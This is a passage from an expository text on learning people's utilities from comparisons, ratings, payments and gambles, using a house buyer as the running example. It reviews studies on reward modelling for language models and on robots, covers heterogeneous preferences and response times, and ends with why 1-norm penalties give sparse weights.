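| Circle areas | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 / 181 | 98 / 181 |
| Ages | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 / 70 | 31 / 70 |
| City distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 / 305 | 84 / 144 |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 144 / 525 | 316 / 525 |
| Piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 / 134 | 66 / 134 |
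| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 / 342 | 251 / 342 |
| Image relevance | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 / 185 | 105 / 185 |

In the 2014 figures, comparing produces fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks, and the gap is by far the largest for city distances, at 29 percentage points. In the 2015 figures, that gap shrinks to 3 points, and scoring produces slightly fewer errors for taglines. Comparing still produces fewer errors in the other six tasks, and clearly fewer for circles and piano notes.

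The tagline task is the most like choosing a house, and it's the one where comparing has no advantage in the later figures. Its "error" is also hard to interpret, because two workers who disagree about a tagline may have different tastes. So these experiments are good evidence that people compare some physical quantities more accurately than they estimate them, but weak evidence about one person's preferences.

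The times are for the whole task. If the ten photographs made five pairs, a worker took about 6 seconds to compare two ages and 7 seconds to estimate one. Most of the time saved would then come from giving half as many answers. Ten estimates also imply an order for all 45 possible pairs of photographs, while five comparisons cover only five of those pairs.

The data processing inequality applies to comparisons calculated from scores, but the workers made their comparisons directly. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by giving each a number and then checking which number is larger. Differences between people's scales can't explain the extra errors, since each converted comparison used two scores from the same worker. More likely, producing a number adds an error of its own. Someone can see at once that one circle is bigger than another without knowing whether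 it fills 30% or 40% of its box.

### When the noise favours each method

Comparisons can produce fewer errors per answer and still give no better an estimate, because a comparison has only two possible outcomes and a score can have many. Shah and colleagues worked out how accurately the utilities can be estimated from each kind of answer. They assume that a score is the true utility plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation σₛ, and that comparisons follow Thurstone's model, with σ now standing for the noise in the difference between two options.

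They then look at the minimax error, which is the average squared error of the best possible estimation method when the true utilities are the hardest ones for it. With d options and a large number n of answers, spread evenly over the options or pairs, the error per option is

scores: σₛ² · d/n

comparisons: between a · σ² · d/n and b · σ² · d/n

where a and b depend only on how widely the utilities range relative to σ. The formula for scores is easy to check. Each option receives n/d scores, and averaging that many independent scores divides the variance by n/d. With 20 houses, 200 scores and a noise level of 1, the squared error is 0.1 per house, and with 400 scores it is 0.05.

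The error for comparisons shrinks at the same rate, so asking ten times as many questions or halving the list of houses helps both methods about equally. The choice between them depends on the noise in each kind of answer and on the range of the utilities. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring the noise first, on a few questions whose true answers are known. That works for city distances, but nobody knows the buyer's true utilities. The agent would have to repeat some questions and see how much her answers vary, which misses any error she makes every time.

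Their bounds are also too loose to settle most real cases. Suppose the utilities run from −1 to 1 and σ is 1. With the constants in the 2014 paper, comparisons are certain to do better only if the noise in a score is more than about 100 times σ. Scores are certain to do better only if their noise is less than about a two-hundredth of σ. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that tighter constants are needed to find the actual boundary.

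Under a standard large-sample approximation, comparisons give a smaller error than scores when there are many options with nearly equal utilities and σ is below about 1.13 times σₛ. If the buyer did compare houses by scoring both in her head and subtracting, σ would be 1.41 times σₛ and the agent should ask for scores, as defenders of scoring claim. But comparisons would need to be only somewhat less noisy than that to give the smaller error.

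Comparisons become less informative relative to scores when the options are far apart. If two houses differ by 2σ, the buyer nearly always gives the same answer, and a comparison provides only about a fifth as much information about the gap as it would if the houses were nearly equal. Scores don't lose precision in this way, at least until she reaches the end of her scale. Scores are therefore better for separating good houses from very bad ones, and comparisons work best when the houses are close in value.

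Shah and colleagues also checked how well each method recovers the true answers in practice. For three of the tasks, they repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the answers from their responses, this time without converting the scores. They measured the squared error after rescaling, and Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one:

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
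|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Scores have the smaller squared error for spelling, where the two kinds of answer were about equally noisy. This fits the theory, but the difference of 0.008 is well within the margin of error. Comparisons recover the order better in all three tasks.

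The result for city distances is doubtful. A tau of 0.085 means that the scores put only about 54% of the pairs in the right order. Both papers report this tau, which matches the 46% error in the 2014 table but is hard to reconcile with the revised figure of 20%. The other two tasks show a smaller advantage for comparisons. Part of that advantage may come from pooling scores from five people with different scales, which wouldn't affect a single buyer.

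### Paintings, captions and legal work

A test of the two methods is more convincing when the same people use both. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. Five experts per category rated each painting from 1 to 5 on composition, colour and three other qualities, and also compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how well the experts agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

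The experts gave 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, which alone would favour comparisons. But Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of judgments. The coarse scale also handicaps ratings, because with 50 paintings and five possible ratings, at least 225 of the 1,225 pairs must tie, however careful the expert is.

Ratings were still useful in the same study because comparisons can't show whether the best painting in a category is excellent or merely the least bad. Zhao and colleagues used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points on the scale from 1 to 5. With these fixed points, the scores produced by two methods of converting comparisons differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them.

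A smaller study shows how the choice of pairs can make comparisons look more reliable. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people how well captions described images. After converting the ratings into comparisons and leaving out ties, the researchers found that two people agreed on 85% of the pairs on average, compared with 95% for direct comparisons. But the captions in the direct comparisons differed by an average of 2.57 points on the original five-point ratings, while the captions that people rated one at a time differed by only about 1.4.

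Minni and colleagues also had people compare two captions for the same image. These were closer in quality, with an average gap of 1.16 points, and agreement was still 90%. This is a fairer test of comparisons, though it used ten questions and eight people.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test on language-model answers. A language model wrote legal documents for 30 tasks, with instructions to make the work excellent, good or intermediate. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the documents, alternating from one task to the next between comparing them in pairs and scoring each one with a rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points. The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and their rubric scores 54.2%, with ties counting as half.

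However, the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons after rewriting the weaker document to reverse which one was longer. They estimate from these that length accounts for about 66% of the amount by which the original comparisons beat chance. Without the effect of length, the lawyers would have matched the intended order only about 56% of the time, hardly better than with the rubric. So people can agree on a comparison by looking at something easy to see, such as length. This isn't necessarily a bias, because thorough legal work tends to be longer.

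The study also tested only one kind of scoring, which used a rubric. A lawyer who thinks a document is excellent can't give it a high mark if the rubric doesn't list what makes it good. On about three quarters of the criteria, documents of different quality got the same number of points. A single overall mark out of 10 might have done better or worse.

Agreement among lawyers or art experts matters less for the house buyer than whether she would give the same answer again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence on this for comparisons. Ten people compared pairs of language-model answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

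If people always picked a side and all the pairs were equally hard, 68% would mean that each answer matched the person's usual preference about 80% of the time. People therefore make many errors when comparing, especially between close options. The retest covered only comparisons, so it can't show whether scores would have been more consistent.

### Learning from ratings

Some researchers who train robots prefer ratings. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that a comparison doesn't show how much better one option is, or whether either is any good. The buyer may prefer house C to a ruin and still be unwilling to live in C.

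In this method, a person watches short clips of a robot and puts each one in a class, such as "bad", "ok" or "good". A neural network predicts the reward for each moment of a clip, and the program adds these up and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. It then divides that range into bands, one per class, so that each band holds as many clips as the person put in that class. Training adjusts the network until the clips tend to fall into the right bands. Because the bands are set from each person's ratings, a harsh rater's classes and a generous rater's classes can produce the same reward function.

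Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out a weakness in this method. It pulls the totals for all the clips in a class towards the middle of the band, even though some "good" clips are better than others. Their own method, R4, uses only the order of the classes:

1. The program picks one clip at random from each class.
2. The network predicts the total reward for each clip.
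3. The program ranks the clips by these totals, using a smoothed form of ranking that lets it work out how a small change in the network would change the ranks.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its class.

Suppose the three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and the network ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is then (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, and it falls to zero when the ranks match the classes. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors and the ranking is exact, a reward function has zero loss exactly when it puts every clip above all the clips in lower classes. The method therefore doesn't determine how large the gaps in reward between clips are.

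So although R4 favors scores, it treats them as a quick way to collect comparisons. If a person sorts 100 clips evenly into five classes, the ratings imply an order for 4,000 pairs. These orders aren't independent, because one careless rating can put dozens of pairs in the wrong order. But if a rough order is enough, rating the clips takes far less work than comparing the pairs one by one.

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on six simulated robot tasks against White and colleagues' method and three methods that learn from comparisons. Given the same number of answers, robots trained with R4 learned significantly faster than those trained with any other method in three tasks, and ended with higher rewards in four. But a program supplied all the answers by looking up the true reward, so the test excluded human error, the main reason for preferring comparisons. R4 also had its own schedule for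 asking questions and its own way of choosing clips, although it did about as well without them in two of three tasks.

In the human part of the study, eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They each chose how many classes to use, from 4 to 12, and could add a lower one if they saw a clip worse than any before. That option deals with the problem of the buyer who used up the end of her scale too early. With 100 ratings per person for each task, R4 did better than White and colleagues' method on both tasks. Nobody made comparisons, so the study shows that R4 makes better use of human ratings, not that people should rate instead of compare.

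### Time and effort

Kharyal and colleagues argue that comparisons may take more human time than ratings, because each one gives little information and requires watching two clips. They didn't measure this. Their participants put the workload of rating at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is low, but they have no matching figure for comparing.

The 20 participants in White and colleagues' study gave 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, so a comparison took about 60% longer. They also found rating less demanding and less frustrating. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study were faster at comparing, taking a median of 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 for a rubric score. For image captions, Minni and colleagues found almost no difference, with a comparison taking 9.45 seconds and a rating 10.16. They also cite a study of paintings in which a comparison took 10 seconds and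 a rating 27.

These results differ largely because the questions take different amounts of work to answer. People have to watch a clip in full either way, so comparing two clips takes nearly twice as much viewing as scoring one. The lawyer has to check a long list of criteria to score a document with a rubric, which takes longer than deciding which of two documents is better. A house buyer could be in either position. If she has already visited both houses, she can say in seconds which she prefers. If she has to visit new houses for each question, the agent can get a score after one visit but needs two for a comparison.

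## Whether comparisons reveal how much better one option is

A comparison doesn't directly measure strength of preference, but a utility function fitted to comparisons still puts gaps of different sizes between options. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the gap between A and B is 1.10 if a buyer picks A in 75% of trials, and 4.60 if she picks A in 99%. The gap measures how consistently she chooses. It also measures how strongly she prefers A only if consistency rises with strength of preference in the way the noise model assumes.

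Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe a case where comparisons don't reveal how much better one option is. In one pair of chatbot replies, the only difference is an obvious spelling mistake in one of them. In another pair, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Nearly everyone picks the better reply in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

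More answers would hardly help, because frequencies close to 100% are very hard to tell apart. A gap of 7 predicts one contrary answer in about 1,100, and a gap of 10 predicts one in about 22,000.

Thurstone's full law, which allows the two impressions to be correlated, explains the spelling case. Two nearly identical texts make nearly the same impression at any moment, so most of the noise cancels out. If each impression has noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation is 0.999, a person will choose the better text 98.7% of the time when the utility gap is only 0.1. With uncorrelated noise, the gap would have to be 3.16 for the same accuracy. A program that assumes uncorrelated noise would therefore overestimate the value of the spelling correction by a factor of about 30.

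### What the noise model has to supply

How often a person chooses one option over another gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes a 1951 gambling study in which Mosteller and Nogee estimated people's utilities from the bets they accepted about half the time. On the remaining bets, people picked the better option more often when the estimated difference in utility was larger.

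But without assumptions about the noise, choice frequencies don't even show which option a person prefers. Suppose that on four days out of five the buyer finds house A better than B by 1, because of its kitchen. On the fifth day the sun is out, and B seems better by 6 because of its garden. She picks A 80% of the time, yet B is better by 0.4 on average, and in a random utility model the average is the true utility. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models exclude this possibility by assuming that the noise in the difference is symmetric.

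Alós-Ferrer and colleagues partly solve this problem using response times, since people usually decide faster when the gap is larger. The agent can conclude that the buyer prefers A, whatever the shape of the noise, if within every time limit she has chosen A at least as often as B. In the example, she would pick B rarely but quickly, so her answers would fail this test and the agent would know not to trust the majority.

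Estimating the size of a gap requires stronger assumptions. When the buyer picked A over B and B over C 75% of the time each, the usual Bradley–Terry model gave A, B and C utilities of 2.20, 1.10 and 0. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider another version, in which utilities are positive and

P(A over B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

This version fits the same figures exactly with utilities of 9, 3 and 1. The step from B to A is now three times the step from C to B, whereas in the usual version the two steps are equal. The difference matters if the buyer has to choose between taking B and bidding for A with an even chance of ending up with C instead. These choices are equally good in the usual version, but in this one the bid is worth 5 and B only 3. Since both versions always predict the same answers, no number of comparisons between houses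 can show which is right.

### Why the same answers can call for different choices

Whitfill and Slocum prove a related result about training language models. Training often improves some replies at the expense of others, so someone has to decide which trade-offs are worth making. When they followed 100 examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, the average loss fell, but 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with.

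They assume that a developer's preferences between whole models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. The utility of a model π is then a sum:

U(π) = sum over all x and y of π(y | x) · r(x, y)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to request x, and r(x, y) is the utility of that reply. All requests must share a unit of utility, but each can have its own zero point. Every model has to answer every request, so a constant added to the utilities of all the replies to one request cancels out when models are compared.

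Comparisons between replies to the same request can't provide that unit. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A corrects a critical medical error on one request, and model B gives slightly better replies to two others. The table adds an invented second developer, who runs a spelling tutor and hardly cares about medical questions:

| Request | Better model | Gap for first developer | Gap for second developer |
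|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.1 |
| Spelling | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Style | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Overall** | | **A better by 99.6** | **B better by 0.3** |

Both developers give the same three answers, so a learning method has to choose the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model. Whitfill and Slocum use this argument, with two requests instead of three, to prove that no method using only ordinal answers can select the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and every set of feasible models.

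The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a method would choose wrongly. It also assumes error-free answers, so it doesn't rule out using errors to estimate the gaps in utility. Whitfill and Slocum argue against that approach with the spelling example and the fact that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which can't show how often people choose each option. A reward model partly makes up for this by learning from similar pairs, but it still learns only how consistently people choose.

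Zhao, Dai and Awasthi treat a language model as a set of strategies, where training determines which strategy answers which request. They show that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best model that training could have reached may be better than the learned one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies.

A strategy that does well everywhere but rarely wins a single comparison is especially likely to lose out. Their example is a model's habit of backtracking to check its own steps, which helps on hard problems but looks like clutter on easy ones. For 50 questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and had another language model stand in for the human judge. It preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Human judges might react differently, but the result shows how comparisons could discourage a useful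 habit.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask about money. A labeller, meaning a person paid to judge replies, says which of two replies is better and the most she would pay to get it instead of the other. Training then looks for the utilities that minimise

sum over all judgments of (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

where w is the payment for replacing reply y with reply y′. If the first developer would pay €100 for the medical correction and 20 cents for each of the other improvements, the payments add up in favour of model A.

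Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method always selects the most preferred feasible model when the data cover every request and every pair of replies. They assume that utility is linear in money, so an extra euro is always worth the same. An honest payment therefore equals the utility gap between two replies, and the fit only has to reproduce that gap. Scores out of 10 would come with the same guarantee if people made no errors and a point meant the same on every request. The theorem shows what information would be enough, but not whether people can provide it.

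Treating utility as linear in price is a reasonable approximation for small sums. It is less plausible for a house, where adding a second €100,000 to the price would probably hurt the buyer more than adding the first.

The payments were also hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research suggesting that people's stated payments don't differ much from what they pay when real money is involved. Exaggeration would do harm only if it were uneven, for instance if people overstated what they would pay for medical accuracy because it sounds responsible. If a labeller exaggerated everything by the same proportion, the effect would cancel out when Whitfill and Slocum divide that labeller's figures by their standard deviation.

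### What the payments added

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments from five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers. The labellers said that stating a payment made each judgment take only about 6 to 10% longer. For some judgments, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. Each pair in the training data had only one labeller. On a small separate set, agreement between labellers was about 67%, so the payments partly reflect who judged each pair.

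Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the payments contain information that comparisons lack by training one model on payments and another on comparisons, then measuring how well each predicted the payments for held-out pairs. The model trained on payments had 55.92% lower squared error. But only that model had been trained to predict payments, so part of its advantage may come from having learned their scale. Rescaling the other model's utility gaps first would have made the test fairer.

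They also argue that the Bradley–Terry model must be wrong because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. This doesn't follow, because the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in a single comparison. The gaps between options can have any distribution across different pairs.

Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three requests, so a labeller could look at all the replies and say which model she preferred overall. Here, direct preference optimisation in effect counts how many requests each model wins, while the payment method adds up the payments. Across 401 trials, the payment method chose a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for counting wins. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials. The labeller preferred the payment method's choice in 32 of these, preferred the other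 choice in 4, and liked both models equally in 12. The problem in the theorem therefore does arise in practice, but counting wins still gave an acceptable answer in most trials.

In a simulation, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the person with a reward model. They trained one language model on the exact gaps in reward between replies, and another only on which reply had the higher reward. Training on the gaps raised the average reward 50% more than training on the comparisons, and raised it further in 2,000 steps than the comparisons did in over 14,000. The setup favoured the payment method because the gaps contained no human error and the comparisons had none of the inconsistency from which the Bradley–Terry model infers strength of preference.

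They then trained language models on the real judgments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, sorted the held-out pairs by whether the better reply was better in substance or in style:

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred reply, all pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Favours the preferred reply, pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
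| Favours the preferred reply, pairs differing in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Favours the preferred reply, pairs differing in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot replies | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments made the model better on substance and worse on style, as intended. But with all pairs counted equally, both models did little better than chance, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results. They describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, a difference of 2.1 percentage points. On three tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, the two models scored within half a point of each other. When Whitfill and Slocum varied how strongly training kept the models close to their starting point, the payment method kept its advantage on the payment-weighted measure, but that advantage ranged from 4 to 28 points.

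### Comparing gambles and bundles

The theorem covers only comparisons between replies to the same request, and defenders of comparisons can fairly object that comparing sets of replies reveals more. If someone shows the first developer all three of model A's replies and all three of model B's, and asks which set is better, she will pick A's. That choice shows that the medical correction is worth more to her than the other two improvements combined. Whitfill and Slocum used the same kind of comparison in their three-request test, where they treated the labeller's answer as the truth.

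Gambles reveal the sizes of the gaps more precisely. An interviewer can carry out von Neumann and Morgenstern's method with comparisons alone, by varying the chance that the bid for A succeeds. With utilities of 7, 6 and 4 for A, B and C, she would answer as follows:

| Chance that the bid for A succeeds | Expected utility of the bid | Her choice | Where B lies on the way from C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
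| 50% | 5.5 | B | Above 50% |
| 75% | 6.25 | Bid | 50% to 75% |
| 62.5% | 5.875 | B | 62.5% to 75% |

The true position is two thirds of the way up, and further questions would narrow the range. The same approach can also show how much more the developer values a medical correction than a spelling one. Suppose she can choose between having the spelling error corrected for certain and a 1% chance of having the medical error corrected. If she takes the chance, the medical correction is worth more than 100 times as much to her.

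People also face such choices in ordinary life. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the harm of treating someone who doesn't need it and 1 − c the harm of failing to treat someone who does. The doctor should treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so a doctor who starts treating at 20% considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If the tests were always conclusive, every doctor would treat exactly the patients who needed it, and we couldn't infer this ratio from their decisions. The spelling and medical corrections are similarly uninformative because almost nobody finds either choice difficult.

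Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to estimate c to within ε grows in proportion to 1/(pε), where p is the density of cases near the doctor's threshold. The observer must also know the probabilities the doctor was acting on. The observer can sometimes still recover c exactly when the doctor ignores part of the evidence.

Comparisons can also measure willingness to pay, though they take more questions than asking the buyer to name a figure. If she will accept a house with a garden for €30,000 more than the same house without one, but not for €50,000 more, the agent learns that the garden is worth between €30,000 and €50,000 to her.

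The philosopher Baccelli lists the usual ways to derive utility differences from choices: decisions under risk, choices over time, and options whose utility is a sum of separate parts. Ge and colleagues could use the third to recover a buyer's weights from error-free comparisons of well-chosen houses. But the sizes of the utility differences they recover depend on assuming that utility is a weighted sum, because any increasing transformation of that sum would fit the buyer's answers equally well.

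Choices involving gambles also reflect a person's attitude to risk. A cautious buyer might insist on an 80% chance of A before giving up B for a gamble between A and C, even though she feels that B is only two thirds of the way up from C to A. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, review the long controversy over whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility measures strength of preference, and give the exact conditions under which the two scales agree.

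The scale from gambles is the right one for deciding whether to bid, because it includes the buyer's caution about risk. It also suits a developer who doesn't know which requests users will send, since choosing a model is then a gamble on what they ask. If the agent wants to know how strongly the buyer feels about a guaranteed outcome, that caution may make the scale misleading.

The strongest practical objection is that gambles are harder to judge than plain options, especially when the probabilities are small. Whitfill and Slocum suggest choices between lotteries for future work. The agent may need only a few such questions. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a result from voting theory in which ordinary comparisons and a small number of cardinal questions are enough to keep the best reachable model within a fixed factor of the chosen one. The number of cardinal questions grows only with the square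 of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

### When several people's answers are pooled

A reward model trained on many people's pooled answers treats disagreement between people as noise, and so represents it as a weak preference.

If everyone prefers one reply to another by 2 units of utility, they pick it 88% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and fitting the model to their choices recovers the gap of 2. If instead half the people prefer the first reply by 6 and the other half prefer the second by 2, the average gap is still 2, but people pick the first reply only 56% of the time overall, so the fitted gap is 0.23.

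When the model learns weights for features, errors like this can also change the relative sizes of those weights. Suppose half of all buyers give safe streets a weight of 2 and gardens a weight of −1, while the other half give them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are then 1 for safe streets and 0 for gardens. But if the differences in the two features are independent and follow standard bell curves, a Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled answers gives gardens nearly a quarter of the weight it gives safe streets. The buyers who dislike gardens often decide based on safety, so their dislike of gardens affects their answers less than the other group's liking for gardens affects theirs.

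*The Sign Estimator*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes using only the direction of each answer. Unlike Bradley–Terry fitting, the sign estimator counts all mistakes equally and chooses the weights that mispredict the fewest answers. This works if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority on any pair then favours the option with the higher average utility, even when its size is misleading. With enough variety in the pairs, the majorities determine the average weights except for their overall scale.

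Finding exactly which utility function makes the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, so the program replaces the sudden jump between right and wrong with a smooth curve and makes it steeper as training goes on. The proven error bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. Under a correct Bradley–Terry model, four times as much would be enough.

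The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people. They gave a language model summaries of survey answers from real individuals and had it estimate how likely each person would be to prefer one reply to another, across 43,834 pairs. They then compared the weights learned from pooled answers with the true average weights:

| Method | Angle between learned and true weights | Pairs where the learned and true averages disagree |
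|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63° | 12% |
| Sign estimator | 41–42° | 8% |

The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted people into groups and fitted each group separately. The improvement is substantial, but with an angle of over 40°, the weights are still far from correct. The researchers also report more accurate predictions on real human-feedback datasets.

Symmetry is a strong assumption. Suppose a change raises utility by 1 for three quarters of people and lowers it by 4 for the rest. Average utility falls by 0.25, but with Bradley–Terry noise about 55% of the pooled answers favour the change. The Bradley–Terry fit and the sign estimator both rank the change as better, because the pooled answers don't show that the minority cares more.

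Response times could reveal how much better one option is. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. The larger the utility gap, the faster the evidence builds up. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this model in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* to prove that if everyone has the same threshold, choices and response times together determine the average preference, even when each person answers only once and anonymously.

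One test of response times used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a small sum of money today and a larger one later. Including response times reduced the angle between the estimated and target weights from between 6° and 7° to about 4°. The gain is small, and the target was an average of separate Bradley–Terry fits for each person, so the test depended on that model being right for individuals. Response times will also be harder to interpret when people compare chatbot replies, because they spend much of the time reading.

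Recording who gave each answer can also reduce the distortion. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even minimal information about the people answering improves the result. An estate agent already has this information, and can fit a separate utility function for each buyer if each one answers enough questions.

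## How most weights are forced to zero

The number of answers an agent needs from a buyer depends partly on the number of weights it has to learn. In CLEO's housing task, combining up to three of the 40 simple conditions gives 10,700 candidate features, each with its own weight. Allowing combinations of four would raise this to 102,090. Campigotto and colleagues assume that a buyer cares about only a few of these features, since people can weigh only a handful of factors at once. They therefore want the weights to be sparse, with nearly all of them exactly zero.

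The squared penalty described earlier doesn't produce such weights. Suppose two houses each satisfy 20 of the 40 conditions and have 10 of these in common. Each house then has 1,175 features that the other lacks. If the buyer picks the first house, a support vector machine with the squared penalty gives all 2,350 features weights of the same size, positive for the first house's features and negative for the second's. She may have chosen the house only because it has a garden and a low crime rate, but the learned function also gives positive weight to every other feature that the second house lacks.

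### Searching every subset

The most direct remedy is to find the best fit with at most k non-zero weights. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) point out in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that this means fitting the model separately to every possible set of k features. There are about 204 billion ways to choose three features from 10,700, and about 5 × 10³⁰ ways to choose nine. At a million fits a second, the search would take more than two days for three features and about 10¹⁷ years for nine. CLEO would have to repeat the search after every answer.

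*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, and that small changes in the data can change which features the search selects. CLEO already solves an NP-hard problem whenever it looks for the best house, so NP-hardness alone doesn't make a method useless. But a house has only 15 attributes, while the learner has to choose among 10,700 features.

A greedy search is much faster. It starts with no features and keeps adding whichever one improves the fit most. The simplest versions never remove a feature, so a bad early choice stays in the model. Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) cover greedy methods in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*.

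### Replacing the count with a sum

CLEO uses the 1-norm penalty instead, which replaces the number of non-zero weights with the sum of their absolute values:

‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|

Statisticians call this approach the lasso, the name Robert Tibshirani gave it in 1996. According to *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), geophysicists were already using the penalty in the 1970s.

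The 1-norm is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If the loss is convex too, weights that no small change can improve are the best possible. The number of non-zero weights is not convex, so this guarantee doesn't hold if we penalize that number instead.

The sum of absolute values, or 1-norm, is a natural replacement for the number of non-zero weights. The sum of |wⱼ|ˢ approaches that number as s approaches 0 and equals the 1-norm when s is 1. Lu explains that the problem remains NP-hard for exponents between 0 and 1, while exponents above 1 don't favour sparse weights. Only an exponent of 1 gives both convexity and sparsity. When all weights lie between −1 and 1, the 1-norm is also the largest convex function that never exceeds the number of non-zero weights.

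### Why the weights reach exactly zero

Suppose the program has to learn a single weight w, and the answers alone would put it at b. With λ as the strength of the penalty, *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* compares two problems:

1-norm: minimise ½(b − w)² + λ|w|

squared penalty: minimise ½(b − w)² + (λ/2)w²

The 1-norm pulls the weight towards zero with a constant strength of λ, however small the weight is. The squared penalty pulls with a strength of λ|w|, which fades as the weight approaches zero. The 1-norm acts like gravity on an object held up by a spring. Gravity pulls just as hard near the floor as higher up, so a heavy enough object will reach the floor. The squared penalty acts like a second spring that pulls the object down in place of gravity. Its pull weakens as it contracts, so the object always stops above the floor.

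For a positive b, the solutions are b − λ (or zero if b is smaller than λ) with the 1-norm, and b/(1 + λ) with the squared penalty. With λ at 1, they are:

| Weight from the answers alone | With the 1-norm | With the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The 1-norm also distorts the weights it keeps. Suppose the answers alone give the garden a weight of 4 and the garage a weight of 2, so a garden is worth two garages. If the 1-norm penalty lowers both weights by 1, they become 3 and 1, and a garden is now worth three garages. The squared penalty would instead halve both weights, which keeps their ratio the same, at least when the program can estimate each weight separately. Searching every subset would leave the weights it keeps at their original values.

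The same effect has a geometric explanation. Bach and colleagues note that adding a penalty is essentially equivalent to limiting the penalty's size. With two weights, the points where |w₁| + |w₂| is at most 1 form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the points where w₁² + w₂² is at most 1 form a disc. Suppose the answers alone would give weights of (2, 0.8), and the program has to choose the nearest point within the limit. In the diamond, that point is the corner (1, 0), where the second weight is zero, while in the disc it is about (0.93, 0.37), where both weights are nonzero.

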